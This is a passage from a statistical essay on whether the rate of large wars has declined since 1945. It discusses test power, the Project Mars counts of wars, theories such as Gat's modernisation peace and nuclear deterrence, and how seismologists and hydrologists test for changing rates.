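Both approaches suggest that the unusual part of the record is the violence of the early twentieth century rather than the calm that followed. In Clauset's simulations, a period as violent as 1914–1939 was much rarer than a long peace, and the clearest breaks that Fagan and colleagues found come just before and just after the World Wars.

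Even a real break would not show that the process behind wars had changed permanently, because the calm and violent spells hinted at in Richardson's data would also produce breaks. If the breaks near 1840, 1910, 1950 and 1994 were all real, the pattern of war sizes has changed about once every fifty years, and there is little reason to expect the present pattern to last a century.

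## How large a change could the tests have missed?

Clauset's simulations, Taleb's fitted line and Braumoeller's comparison of power laws all failed to find a change in the danger of war. How much that matters depends on each test's power, which is the probability that it would have found a change if there had been one. Statistics Done Wrong's *Statistical power and underpowered statistics* introduces the idea with a gambler who suspects an opponent's coin is unfair.

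Suppose the coin lands on heads 60% of the time. In ten tosses, the gambler needs at least nine heads to reject the hypothesis of a fair coin at the conventional 5% level, and this happens only about 5% of the time. The gambler therefore learns almost nothing about the coin from failing to reject after ten tosses. In 100 tosses, the gambler needs at least 59 heads, which happens about 62% of the time.

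Low power is common in research on politics. *Quantitative Political Science Research Is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 16,000 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 articles. Even on generous assumptions, the median analysis had about 10% power, so it would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten.

### If the rate of large wars had halved

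Take Clauset's large wars, which came once every 6.2 years up to 1939. Given the next 64 years of data, a test at the 5% level rejects the no-change hypothesis only if four or fewer large wars began. The table shows how often the test would detect changes of different sizes:

| True change in the rate in 1940 | Large wars expected in 64 years | Chance that the test rejects "no change" |
|---|---|---|
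| None | 10.4 | 2% (a false alarm) |
| Down by a quarter | 7.8 | 11% |
| Down by half | 5.2 | 41% |
| Down by three-quarters | 2.6 | 88% |

So if the danger of large wars had suddenly halved, the test would probably have missed it. These figures also assume that we know the old rate exactly. If the test allows for the old rate being an estimate from 19 wars, the chance of detecting a halving falls to about one in three. Even if the old rate were known, the test would need nearly 130 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, the level researchers usually aim for. This makes Clauset's waiting time of 100 to 140 years less surprising.

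Suppose someone thinks the rate is equally likely to have halved or stayed the same. If they then learn only that the test did not reject "no change", their probability of a halving should fall from 50% to about 38%, so the result is only weak evidence for stability.

The number of wars is more informative than the test's verdict, and here it favors a halved rate over an unchanged one. Five large wars began in those 64 years, and a count of exactly five is about 5.6 times as likely under the halved rate as under the old one. That factor overstates the evidence for a halving, because it assumes that the violent years before 1940 are a reliable norm. Still, it would be odd to read the same five wars as evidence that nothing changed.

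### When nothing has happened at all

For a war on the scale of the World Wars, the count since 1945 is zero. A simple formula called the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still compatible with such a record. In a Poisson process with rate λ, the probability of no events in n years, exp(−λn), equals 5% when λn is about 3, so

highest rate not rejected at the 5% level ≈ 3/n

For 81 years, that is 3.7% a year, or one such war every 27 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next decade would be about 31%. A rate of zero also fits the record, so we can't tell from the quiet alone whether these wars have become impossible or happen about once a generation.

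The quiet since 1945 can't rule out an increase in the danger either. If such wars used to come twice a century, the rate could have nearly doubled in 1945, to 3.7% a year, without being rejected at the 5% level. That figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. Lower rates make the quiet more likely, and at 3.7% a year the chance of 81 years without such a war is only about one in twenty.

The evidence is clearer for more common events. On Siverson and Ward's list, there were nine wars with major powers on both sides from 1816 to 1945, and only the Korean War since. At the old rate, we would expect 5.6 such wars in the 81 years since 1945. The probability of one or none is about 0.02, or about 0.06 if we allow for the uncertainty in estimating the old rate from nine wars. This is moderate evidence that major powers now fight each other less often.

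### The tests on Project Mars

Including more wars gives a test more power. Spagat and colleagues did this in their March 2023 working paper, using Project Mars. They chose a minimum size, counted the wars at least that large in the 151 years from 1800 to 1950, and multiplied that count by 61/151 to predict the number from 1951 to 2011. They calculated the probability of seeing so few wars in the later period if the earlier rate had continued, and repeated this for every possible minimum size.

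For wars of all sizes, the earlier rate was 1.34 a year, which predicts 82 wars in the later period. There were 49. The other rows below apply the same method to counts that the study gives or implies, with sizes based on its low estimates of soldiers killed:

| Size of war | 1800–1950 | Predicted for 1951–2011 | Observed | Change in rate | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 203 | 82 | 49 | −40% | below 0.0001 |
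| Smaller half (up to 4,178 killed) | 105 | 42 | 21 | −50% | below 0.001 |
| Larger half | 98 | 40 | 28 | −29% | 0.03 |
| Largest quarter | about 49 | 20 | about 14 | −29% | 0.11 |
| Above 100,000 killed | 10 | 4.0 | 4 | −1% | 0.62 |

Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large fall in the total number of wars. The evidence for a fall among the larger half of wars is weaker than its p value suggests, because the method treats the earlier rate as known. Comparing the two periods without that assumption gives a p value of about 0.06 for the larger half and still below 0.001 for all wars.

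The result also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. The rate after 1950 was much lower than in the nineteenth century (p < 0.0001), but the difference from 1900–1950 is less clear. The study's p value for that comparison is 0.07, which looks two-sided, and the one-sided test in the table would give about 0.04. Allowing for error in the earlier rate, which is based on only 53 wars, raises the one-sided value to about 0.11. Much of the strong overall result therefore comes from the many wars of the nineteenth century.

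The evidence for a change is stronger when deaths are divided by world population. Spagat and colleagues can then reject the no-change hypothesis at the strict 2.5% level for minimum war sizes of up to 2.7 soldiers killed per 100,000 people using the low estimates, or 3.9 using the high ones. At today's population, those minimums equal 200,000 to 300,000 soldiers killed. At the 10% level, they can reject it for minimums of up to about 700,000 to 800,000. Like other results that depend on population, though, this is weak evidence that the process itself changed.

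*The Decline of Conventional War* (Spagat, 2023), a set of slides, also graphs average deaths per year from each start date to 2011. The line drops steeply around 1950 and keeps falling, which Spagat calls an obvious downward trend. The graph is less persuasive than the tests, because an average of this kind has to fall once it no longer includes the largest war. A stationary process with one enormous war in the middle would produce much the same drop.

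One of the study's endnotes shows how easily a test can miss a real change. The researchers tested whether the yearly number of wars from 1800 to 2011 fits a Poisson process and got a p value of 0.39. This result gives no reason to reject a constant rate, even though the rate fell by 40% during those years. Like Richardson's and Clauset's checks of fit, the test does not use the order of events, so it has little chance of detecting a moderate change from one period to the next.

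### Too few wars, or no decline?

Spagat and colleagues think their tests found nothing among the largest wars because there are so few of them. To check, they calculated how often the test would detect slowdowns of 10% to 50% at different starting rates. For wars as common as those in the larger half, it would detect a 30% slowdown less than half the time. It would usually detect a slowdown of 40% or 50%, even for somewhat rarer wars, but would usually miss one of 10% or 20%, even if wars began as often as they did in the nineteenth century.

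The test's power falls quickly as the wars get larger. By the same method, the test has about a 27% chance of detecting a 30% slowdown in the largest quarter of wars. For wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed, the old rate predicts only four in 61 years, so the test can reject that rate only if there are none. If the rate of these wars had halved, the chance of seeing none would be about 13%.

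Catastrophes are hard to forecast from their past frequency because the very large events that do most of the damage are too rare to show a trend. Small events are common enough to show one, so forecasters usually assume that large events follow the same trend. That would be reasonable if large wars were small wars that escalated, and if the chance of escalation had stayed the same.

The Mars counts give some reason to doubt that wars of every size slowed by 40%. If they had, and the groups differed only in sample size, the estimates would scatter around 40% in every group. In the table, the estimated change is 50% for the smaller half of wars, 29% for the larger half, and almost zero for wars with more than 100,000 deaths. Low power explains why a test fails to reach significance, but not why an estimate is close to zero.

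The pattern could still be chance. Differences as large as the one between the two halves are common even when the underlying change is the same in both, and four very large wars are too few to establish anything by themselves. If the boundary is moved back one year, so that Korea falls in the later period, there are nine very large wars before it and five after it. The old rate predicts 3.7 for the later period, so the slowdown becomes an increase. It is fair to say that small conventional wars have become much rarer, but nobody knows whether very large ones have.

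### How different could the power laws have been?

Clauset and Braumoeller compared the slopes of power laws before and after the Second World War, and this comparison has the same problem. In an appendix, the Mars researchers drew samples of 50 artificial wars from power laws with known exponents. When the true exponent was 1.7, about 15% of the samples gave an estimate below 1.6, and most researchers would regard such an estimate as indistinguishable from Clauset's 1.53. But a war at least a thousand times the minimum size is four times as likely with an exponent of 1.5 as with one of 1.7.

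Samples of 50 are also larger than the real one. Only 17 of the CoW wars since 1945 are large enough for the power law to apply, compared with about 34 before. With those numbers, the exponent would have to rise from 1.53 to about 1.86 for a test at the 5% level to have a 50% chance of detecting the change. That rise would cut the chance of a war growing to a hundred times the minimum size from 8.7% to 1.9%. The test would therefore miss a fall of nearly 80% in the risk of such escalation half the time. It could also miss a large increase.

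Fagan and colleagues tested their change-point method on artificial records in which a change was much easier to detect. Each record had 600 wars, and the change in the exponent cut the chance of a war growing a hundredfold by a factor of ten. The method's success on these records is good evidence that it can detect a dramatic change with plenty of data, but weaker evidence that it can detect a moderate change among a few dozen wars.

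Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel put this complaint in the title of *Underpowered Power Law Research and the Decline of War Question*, the 2024 working paper that *Is War Less Deadly?* cites in favour of a lognormal. Their earlier appendix compared the power law and the lognormal directly and found them equally plausible, both for CoW and for Mars. When they fitted many curves to all the CoW wars, the more flexible generalised gamma came first, with a score of 2,140 on Akaike's criterion (lower is better), against 2,174 for the power law and 2,188 for the lognormal. That ranking puts the power law at a slight disadvantage, because Clauset applied it only to wars above 7,061 deaths. The direct comparison is more relevant to forecasts, which depend on the largest wars.

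### The probability of a decline

Spagat and colleagues also estimated the probability that war has declined, which a p value does not give. They started with a prior, a range of beliefs about the rate of war after 1950, and updated it with the 49 wars that took place. They then calculated how often a rate drawn at random from the updated beliefs was lower than one drawn from the prior.

The answer was 0.91 when they centred the prior on the rate for 1800–1950, and 0.79 when they centred it on the lower rate for 1900–1950. These figures are conservative because the prior covers a wide range of rates, including low ones, so a random draw from it is sometimes below the updated estimate, however clear the data. The old rate itself was higher than 99% of the updated range with the first prior and 94% with the second. A simpler approach is to estimate the rates in the two periods separately, treating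 all rates as equally plausible beforehand. This gives a probability of decline above 99.9% relative to 1800–1950 and about 90% relative to 1900–1950.

For larger wars, the choice of baseline has the opposite effect. Spagat and colleagues find stronger evidence of decline with a prior based on 1900–1950 than with one based on the whole period, because the early twentieth century had fewer wars than the nineteenth but more very large ones. Under the simpler approach, the probability of a decline after 1950 in wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed is about 44% relative to 1800–1950 and about 88% relative to 1900–1950.

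The same four wars therefore support either roughly even odds of a decline or fairly high confidence in one, depending on whether the earlier danger is measured over 151 years or 51. Clauset's counts depend on the same choice, and more careful statistics can't remove that dependence.

### What has happened since 2011?

The Mars data end in 2011, so Spagat and colleagues asked how many wars would have to begin between 2012 and 2031 for the no-change hypothesis not to be rejected at the 5% level. The number is four for the largest quarter of wars. Their method gives about 13 for the larger half and 43 for wars of all sizes.

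Forty-three wars in twenty years is very unlikely, since only 16 would begin at the pace seen after 1950. Thirteen or more wars in the larger half is more likely, with a chance of about one in seven if wars of that size keep beginning at the rate of 1951–2011.

On the data up to 2011, the test for the largest quarter of wars doesn't reject the no-change hypothesis, so four new wars of that size would prevent a future rejection rather than overturn an existing one. They wouldn't mean that the world had become more dangerous. The average for 1951–2011 was between four and five such wars every twenty years, so there is about a two-in-three chance of reaching four even if nothing has changed since 1950. There were five between 1992 and 2011, and all began before 1998.

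The war in Ukraine certainly counts. *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (Meduza, 2026) reports an estimate by Meduza and Mediazona, another independent Russian news outlet, that includes missing troops for the first time. *Estimates of Russians killed in Ukraine surpass all combined US war deaths* (Barrett, 2026) also gives a figure above 700,000. *Russia suffers record troop losses in one day* (Cole) cites a lower figure of up to 450,000, from data that hackers reportedly took from Russia's statistics agency.

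Cole also quotes President Zelensky as saying in February that at least 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed and many more were missing. Adding this to the lowest and highest Russian figures gives roughly 505,000 to 775,000 deaths. Mars lists 544,000 to 718,000 deaths for the Korean War, so the two wars are about the same size.

In March 2023, Spagat and colleagues described Ukraine as just one war, which could not reverse their findings on its own. By December 2026 it is probably not the only recent war in the largest quarter. Mars includes conventional civil wars, and at least two since 2011 may qualify. Tens of thousands of soldiers died in Ethiopia's Tigray war of 2020–2022, and the war in Sudan, which began in 2023, caused 12,200 battle deaths in 2025 alone. The war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria may be a fourth. Whether each war meets the Mars definition is a matter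 of judgement, especially where one side is a militia.

When the test is extended to the end of 2026, its result depends heavily on those judgements. If Ukraine is the only new war in the largest quarter, the p value is about 0.03, and the decline in such wars becomes significant for the first time. With three new wars, the p value is about 0.07, and with four it is about 0.10. Treating the earlier rate as an estimate raises the 0.03 to about 0.06.

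Including Ukraine, five wars have each killed more than 100,000 soldiers in the 76 years since 1950. At the rate from 1800 to 1950, we would expect 5.03. If the Tigray war also killed more than 100,000 soldiers, as some estimates suggest, such wars have been slightly more frequent since 1950 than before.

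## Can knowledge of causes settle what the counts cannot?

Counts of past wars can't show whether the largest ones have become rarer, but counts aren't the only evidence. An engineer who has watched a dam go up doesn't need a century of flood records to know that the town below it is safer. Researchers have proposed several such dams for war. Each should have lowered the danger at a different time and place:

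| Proposed cause | When the danger should fall | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | From 1949, when a second country had the bomb | Between nuclear powers and their close allies |
| Trade and modernisation | Gradually, from the early nineteenth century | Among industrial economies |
| Norm against conquest | After 1945 | Everywhere, but for annexation more than for other uses of force |
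| Peacekeeping | Gradually, in the decades after 1950 | Where a war has recently ended |
| Caution learned in Korea | After 1953 | Among the United States, the Soviet Union and China |

Comparing the years before and after 1950 can't test all of these. A decline that began in 1815 would be well under way in both periods. Peacekeeping mostly stops finished wars from starting again, so it would hardly affect a count of new wars between states. Spagat and colleagues think peacekeeping works, but they don't claim it caused a sudden change in 1950.

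### Gat's modernisation peace

The Israeli scholar of war Azar Gat offers the most ambitious explanation, which he calls the "modernization peace". In the subtitle of his 2024 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, he describes it as "the Explanation that Refutes or Subsumes All Others".

Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, argues that before industrialization, output grew slowly and rising populations used up the gains, so a ruler who wanted more wealth usually had to take it from someone else. Industrial growth has since raised output per person 30- to 50-fold. Countries could get rich by investing at home and selling abroad, and where markets were open they didn't need to own a territory to profit from it. In his view, peace became more profitable, but war did not become more expensive relative to wealth.

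He dates the decline from 1815. The three longest periods without a war among the great powers all came after that year (1815–1854, 1871–1914 and since 1945), and two of them ended before nuclear weapons existed. If great powers had fought at a constant rate since 1500, their three longest peaces would all fall after 1815 only about 6% of the time. But choosing 1815 as the dividing line favors finding a decline, because one of the long peaces begins that year. The 1871–1914 peace also shrinks from 43 years to 33 if Japan was already a great power when it attacked Russia in 1904.

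Gat's other figures are better evidence of a decline. From 1815 to 1914, industrialising countries fought each other about a third as often as in previous centuries. Austria and Prussia, neither of them a democracy, fought between a quarter and a third as much as in the century before. Gat attributes the decline to industrialisation, but Austria, Prussia and Russia were still mostly agricultural during the first long peace, so the diplomatic system that the great powers set up in 1815 fits those decades better.

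The World Wars are the obvious problem. By the early twentieth century, exports and imports together equaled about half of national output in Britain and France and over a third in Germany, yet they went to war. Gat replies that the great powers had begun to close their empires to outsiders, which made territory worth fighting for again. In the 1930s they shut out most foreign goods, and Germany and Japan set out to conquer empires of their own.

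This is plausible, but it makes peace conditional on open trade, so a forecaster needs to know how often that condition fails. One failure in the 211 years since 1815 implies about a 21% chance that another will begin in the next fifty years, but a single case is compatible with any chance from under 1% to over 70%.

Gat's most specific claim, made in Ukraina Moderna's interview *There is a very strong challenge to the liberal world order* (2026), is that wars between states and civil wars have both disappeared among countries that produce more than $20,000 per person. The invasion of Ukraine doesn't contradict this, because Russia is outside the group. In the chapter *After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine Is the Decline of War a Delusion?* (2024), he accuses those who say "we told you so" of comparing unlike things.

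The eight interstate conflicts of 2025 also fit his claim, since none had rich countries on both sides, but they support it only weakly. If a quarter of the world's countries are rich, only about 6% of all pairs consist of two rich countries, so eight conflicts between randomly chosen pairs would include no such pair about 60% of the time.

Whether a country meets the income threshold also depends on how income is measured. Gat puts China at $13,000 per person, using market exchange rates. Adjusted for local prices, both China and Russia are above $20,000. Gat attributes Russia's wars to its dependence on raw materials, which he thinks leaves it with only force to influence its neighbours. Perhaps, then, the kind of economy matters more than income.

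His best evidence is about which countries fear each other. In *Is War Declining?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2021), he points out that the Netherlands and Belgium no longer fear a German or French invasion, which is new in their history. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are not fond of one another, but the neighbours they fear are China and North Korea. Governments' budgets and military plans show each year what they fear, so this evidence builds up much faster than evidence from wars.

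Statistical studies give him partial support. Castelli (2016) reports that modernisation is linked to fewer deadly conflicts, independently of democracy or capitalism. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, found that pairs of democracies with stronger trade ties have fewer military disputes. For other pairs, including the United States and China, the link is weak or almost absent.

*Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025) is a sixteen-author exchange about Gat's article in the same journal. Several of the sixteen had already offered their own explanations of the peace. According to Cato Unbound's *Two Questions* (2011), Erik Gartzke holds a view close to Gat's, that modern states usually gain more from trade than from plunder. Michael Mousseau, quoted by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, is more confident and places the world in the "endgame of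 a five-century-long trajectory toward permanent peace and prosperity". Dale Copeland has long argued that trade restrains a government only while it expects the trade to last. If he is right, a wave of tariffs could raise the risk of war before trade has fallen much.

### Peace that someone has to maintain

Braumoeller's explanation, that peace depends on particular international orders, leads to a different forecast. The Concert of Europe broke down, and the present order could too. If he is right, the rate of war since 1945 is a reasonable guide to the future only while that order lasts.

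Braumoeller's explanation is hard to separate from Gat's, because most of the rich countries at peace with one another are also democracies and American allies. To tell them apart, we'd need to see the order fail while the wealth remained. That test may have begun. In the 2026 interview, Gat says that the United States is no longer willing to stand behind the liberal order it has supported since 1945, and he compares events to "watching a train crash in slow motion". Yet he is sure that American talk about Canada and Greenland was never going to lead to war. Continued peace among the rich countries without American backing would be evidence for modernisation, while a move to arm against each other would support Braumoeller's explanation.

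The norm against conquest may depend on the same country. In an interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2018), Fazal says that this norm took hold after the Second World War, not after the 1928 pact in which governments renounced war, and she stresses America's part in promoting it. The main evidence for it is another count of zero. The political scientist Stuart Kaufman quotes a summary of Pinker's argument, according to which no internationally recognised state has disappeared through conquest since 1945. (South Vietnam did disappear in 1975, though people usually call that a reunification.)

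Fazal doubts that norms have reduced war itself. Her 2025 review, *Is War in Decline?*, accepts only that great powers fight each other less, and concludes that norms, laws and institutions have changed how people discuss and present war more than whether they fight. A government can keep to the letter of the law by, for instance, leaving a war undeclared or not seizing large areas of land. Fazal allows that such superficial changes may lead to deeper ones, and that talking about war as something bad may eventually help to reduce it.

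The political scientist John Mueller was more optimistic. In 2021 he argued that war between states was declining and that international society no longer needed war. Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. Mueller returned to the argument in *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (2024). One war can't refute a claim about a long-run trend. But Russia was trying to annex land from a recognised state, so the invasion weakens the case for a norm against conquest more than it weakens most of the other explanations.

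### When a flat total hides two trends

Several of these causes should work in some places and not in others, so tests that use world totals can miss their effects. Suppose large wars used to begin in Europe at an average rate of 0.10 a year, and at the same rate in the rest of the world. Then Europe's rate falls to 0.02 while the rate elsewhere rises to 0.18. The world total stays at 0.20 a year, so a test on the total would detect a change only by chance. A test on Europe alone, with 64 years of data and a known earlier rate, would detect the fall about 86% of the time.

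A forecaster who assumed that the world total would stay stable could be badly wrong. Europe's rate is only 0.02 a year, so it can't fall by more than that. If it fell to zero while the rate elsewhere rose by another 0.08, the world total would rise by 30%, to 0.26, after a long period without change.

Something like this happened in the nineteenth century. Gat calls 1815 to 1914 the most peaceful century in European history. Project Mars shows a violent century worldwide, partly because European armies were conquering much of Africa and Asia. Both descriptions are accurate, but a count limited to wars in Europe would miss the ones Europeans were fighting elsewhere.

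Opposite trends in different variables can also cancel. The number of pairs of states has grown while the rate of war per pair has fallen. In the Correlates of War data, wars began more often after 1950, but a smaller share of them grew large. A single cause can also work in both directions. Wealth makes foreign land less worth taking, but it also pays for the ships and aircraft that let a country fight far from home.

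However, splitting the data brings back the problem of searching, because a researcher who tests six regions separately has six chances of a false alarm. A theory helps if it specifies the region before anyone looks at the numbers. Gat's theory meets this condition only in part, because he drew the boundary of his peaceful zone after seeing which countries were at peace.

### Deterrence and the worst war

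According to the theory of nuclear deterrence, leaders avoid wars that would destroy their own country. Cato Unbound reports that Andrew Mack, a global security researcher, dismisses the theory because nuclear powers have fought in many wars. But the theory requires only that they avoid fighting each other. Even that has exceptions. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought each other in 1999 and 2025, although both conflicts stayed small.

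Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, tested the broader idea that military strength prevents war, using 75 years of data from many countries. Higher spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run but led to a small, lasting decline in the long run. This result concerns how often countries fight, so we can't use it to estimate how bad a war would be if nuclear deterrence failed.

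Suppose that before 1945 the world had a great-power war once every 50 years, with an average of 20 million deaths. Deterrence then makes such wars ten times rarer, but the next one would kill a billion people:

| | Before deterrence | With deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between great-power wars | 50 years | 500 years |
| Average deaths per war | 20 million | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths per year | 400,000 | 2 million |
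| Probability of 81 years without one | 20% | 85% |

In this example deterrence works, and the long peace is good evidence of this because it is over four times as likely with deterrence as without it. But expected deaths are five times higher with deterrence. Deterrence would reduce them only if the average war killed fewer than 200 million people.

No record of past battle deaths can settle whether that condition holds. A record with no war between the great powers since 1945 has a probability of 85% whether the next such war would kill 20 million people or a billion. Smaller conventional wars don't help much either. Even after a nuclear war, a data set of battle deaths would leave out most of the dead, who would be civilians.

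We can conclude from knowledge of causes, though not from the counts, that the worst possible war is now far larger than it was in 1939. The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and physicists know what each type can do to a city, so we don't need a sample of nuclear wars to reach this conclusion.

Estimating how often deterrence will fail is much harder. Crises are more common than wars, but there are still too few to estimate the risk precisely. If the world had come through ten serious nuclear crises without a nuclear war, a test at the 5% level would still not reject a risk as high as 26% per crisis. Historians can learn more from records of what leaders considered at the time than from counting crises. Spagat and colleagues cite work by the historian Rosemary Foot showing that the Korean War came perilously close to going nuclear. That can be read as evidence that deterrence worked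 or that the world was lucky.

### Explanations found afterwards

Spagat and colleagues also use Korea to explain why the pattern of war might have changed around 1950. North Korea tried to conquer the South and failed. The United Nations forces, mostly American and South Korean, then tried to take over the North and also failed. Both sides learned from the war that trying to overturn the existing division of the world by force was very risky.

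The Korean War also gave American policymakers the idea of a limited war. General Matthew Ridgway recalled that before Korea the concept "never entered our councils". According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, during and just after the war many American policymakers went from thinking a nuclear war could be won to accepting coexistence with the Soviet Union and China.

This account is sensible, but Spagat and colleagues looked for historical reasons why 1950 might matter only after researchers had found that year by searching the data. If the search had settled on 1965, as Hjort's early analysis did, they could have pointed to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the test-ban treaty that followed it. Somebody would probably have found a plausible explanation whether or not the danger had changed, so this one is only weak evidence that it did.

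In 1980, long before anyone searched the data for a break, the political scientist Robert Jervis called the Korean War the turning point of the Cold War, so the idea was not invented to fit the data. But he was explaining how the Cold War became more intense. Of the seven features he lists of the Cold War at its height, five appeared only after Korea, including high defence budgets, large armies in Europe and anti-communist commitments around the world. Someone given that list in 1953 could reasonably have predicted more wars.

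The explanation also affects the statistics. If leaders learned their caution from the Korean War, the war belongs in the earlier, more dangerous period. Counting it there also makes the later period look calmest.

A prediction made before the quiet began deserves more weight. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces must from then on be to avert wars. Anyone who took that as a forecast could test the 1940s as a dividing line without correcting for a search of the whole record for possible dividing lines. In Clauset's data, this means using the probability of 0.10 instead of 0.62. But in 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. If they had, people would now remember his forecast instead of Brodie's.

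Modernisation theory is older, so it has faced more tests. Gat notes that John Stuart Mill saw its logic in the 1840s and that Norman Angell repeated it before the First World War. The theory did well until 1914, failed terribly for three decades and has done well since. Although that record is better than a theory invented in 1990 could have, it is worse than Gat's subtitle suggests.

Causal arguments can also change a forecaster's prior. Spagat and colleagues suggest that the history of the early Cold War might justify starting with a lower expected rate of war after 1950, before looking at the later data. Because there have been so few large wars, that starting point strongly affects the conclusion. If a catastrophe used to come once a century and its rate may have halved in 1945, the 81 quiet years since then would raise one forecaster's belief in the halving from 20% to 27%, and another's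 from 70% to 78%. The two would still disagree as much as before. If the second forecaster chose 70% because the world has been so quiet since 1945, they would be counting the same 81 years twice.

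## What have floods and earthquakes shown about tests for a changing rate?

Seismologists and hydrologists have better records than people who study war. Instruments have measured large earthquakes all over the world since about 1900, and thousands of gauges record rain and river levels. Yet both groups have argued over whether the danger has changed. Seismologists began arguing after a run of giant earthquakes, though nobody had a convincing reason to expect more of them. Hydrologists have a strong reason to expect change, because the climate is warming, but the change is hard to see in any one river's record.

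### The giant earthquakes of 2004–2011

In December 2004, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile in February 2010, and a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan in March 2011. A conference abstract, *The Recent Rate of Great Earthquakes*, reports five earthquakes of at least magnitude 8.5 since 2004, compared with 11 between 1900 and 2004. Some seismologists suspected that earthquake activity had increased worldwide.

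Earthquake magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one extra unit means about 32 times as much energy. Shearer and Stark (2012), in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, found that the number of large quakes falls about 20-fold with each unit. The energy released therefore follows a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.87. The exponent is below 2, as it is for wars, so a few of the largest quakes release most of the energy.

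A raw list of earthquakes can't follow a Poisson process because big quakes set off others nearby. Shearer and Stark therefore removed every quake that came within three years and 1,000 kilometres of an earlier, larger one. This strict rule removed the magnitude 8.6 and 8.5 quakes off Sumatra in 2005 and 2007, which many seismologists wouldn't call aftershocks. But the question was whether distant quakes, such as those in Chile and Japan, were connected.

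They then tested for a constant rate in several ways. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the dates with an even spread over the whole record. The dispersion test, like Richardson's, checks whether the counts vary too much from one short period to the next. The p values were:

| Magnitude | Quakes included | Number | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 or more | All | 1,756 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
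| 7.0 or more | Without aftershocks | 759 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 7.5 or more | All | 444 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 7.5 or more | Without aftershocks | 330 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 8.0 or more | All | 82 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 8.0 or more | Without aftershocks | 75 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Tests for a changing rate can mislead, as the top row shows. Both tests decisively reject a constant rate for the 1,756 quakes, even though the global danger may not have changed. Local aftershocks are enough to explain the result, and neither test rejects a constant rate once they are removed.

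Michael (2011), in *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes*, reached the same conclusion using other tests on earthquakes of magnitude 7 or greater. According to the blog post *Clustering of large earthquakes* (2011), at least 30% of his simulated records were as clustered as the real one.

### How surprising was the cluster?

Shearer and Stark also generated 100,000 random histories, each with the real number of quakes scattered over the 111 years to August 2011, and counted how many had the features that had caused alarm:

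| Feature of the real record | Share of random histories with it |
|---|---|
| Nine of the 75 quakes of magnitude 8 or more within 6.2 years | 85% |
| Three of the 16 quakes of 8.5 or more within 6.2 years | 97% |
| Three of the six quakes of 8.8 or more within 6.2 years | 14% |
| A gap of about 40 years without a quake of 8.5 or more | 1.3% |

The chance of nine or more quakes of magnitude 8 in a 6.2-year period chosen in advance is only about 2%. It rises to 85% if the period can fall anywhere. The chance of a quiet spell in Clauset's record of large wars rises in much the same way.

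The long gap from 1965 to 2004 looks harder to dismiss, but it depends on small differences in magnitude. Two seismologists, Charles Bufe and David Perkins, had earlier put the probability of a similar gap at just 0.5%. They set their threshold at magnitude 8.4, and three quakes of 8.3 had occurred during the gap. Individual magnitudes are uncertain by about 0.1, so measurements can barely distinguish those three quakes from ones that would have ended the gap.

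To measure the effect of choosing such features after seeing the data, Shearer and Stark made 1,000 more random catalogues, all with a constant underlying rate, and searched each one for its most surprising cluster. They tried 11 minimum magnitudes and clusters of 2 to 15 quakes. They found a cluster that looked significant at the 5% level in 74% of the catalogues, and one that looked significant at the 1% level in 30%.

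This is good evidence against reading much into the gap, since nobody in 1965 had a reason to predict forty years without giant earthquakes.

### What the earthquake tests could have missed

If the true rate of magnitude 8 quakes had doubled in December 2004, even a test of the right 6.2-year period, chosen in advance, would have detected the change only about half the time. Shearer and Stark calculated how many extra quakes in the following year would have made one of their tests reject a constant rate. It would have taken seven of magnitude 8 and above, about ten times the yearly average, or three of magnitude 8.5 and above, about twenty times the average.

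Small measurement errors can also change the apparent rate. If seismologists began to rate every large quake 0.1 magnitude units too high, the apparent rate above any threshold would rise by about 35%. Some specialists have suggested lowering older magnitudes by 0.2 to match modern records, which would change the apparent earlier rate by much more.

Shearer and Stark accept that the data don't settle the matter, so they also rely on physics. Quakes between magnitude 7 and 8 were about as common as usual during the cluster. There should have been many more of them if giant quakes were setting off others around the world in the way they set off aftershocks. They also cite a search of thirty years of records that found the passing waves of big quakes did not set off quakes above magnitude 5 more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

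Bufe thought the waves might weaken faults already close to failing. In Live Science's *Are We in an Age of Great Earthquakes?*, he gave a better than 50% chance of another magnitude 9 quake in the next decade or so. None came in the ten years after the Japanese quake. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because the long-run rate of five such quakes in 111 years implied a 64% chance of a decade without one.

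The cluster did give forecasters a reason to change their estimates. Before it, the record had three magnitude 9 quakes in 105 years, or 2.9 a century. Including Sumatra and Japan raised the average to 4.5. A forecaster could reasonably raise the estimated base rate while still assuming that the true rate was constant. Michael recommends using the longest possible record, except where aftershocks are still under way.

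### When one year resembles the next

Wet years tend to follow one another because soils and aquifers store water, and slow changes in the oceans can keep a region wet or dry for years. Hydrologists have no simple rule for removing this clustering from their records, like the one seismologists can use to remove most aftershocks.

Hydrologists often look for trends with the Mann–Kendall test. It takes every pair of years, adds one if the later year had the bigger flood and subtracts one if it had the smaller:

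S = Σ sign(xⱼ − xᵢ), over all pairs in which year i comes before year j

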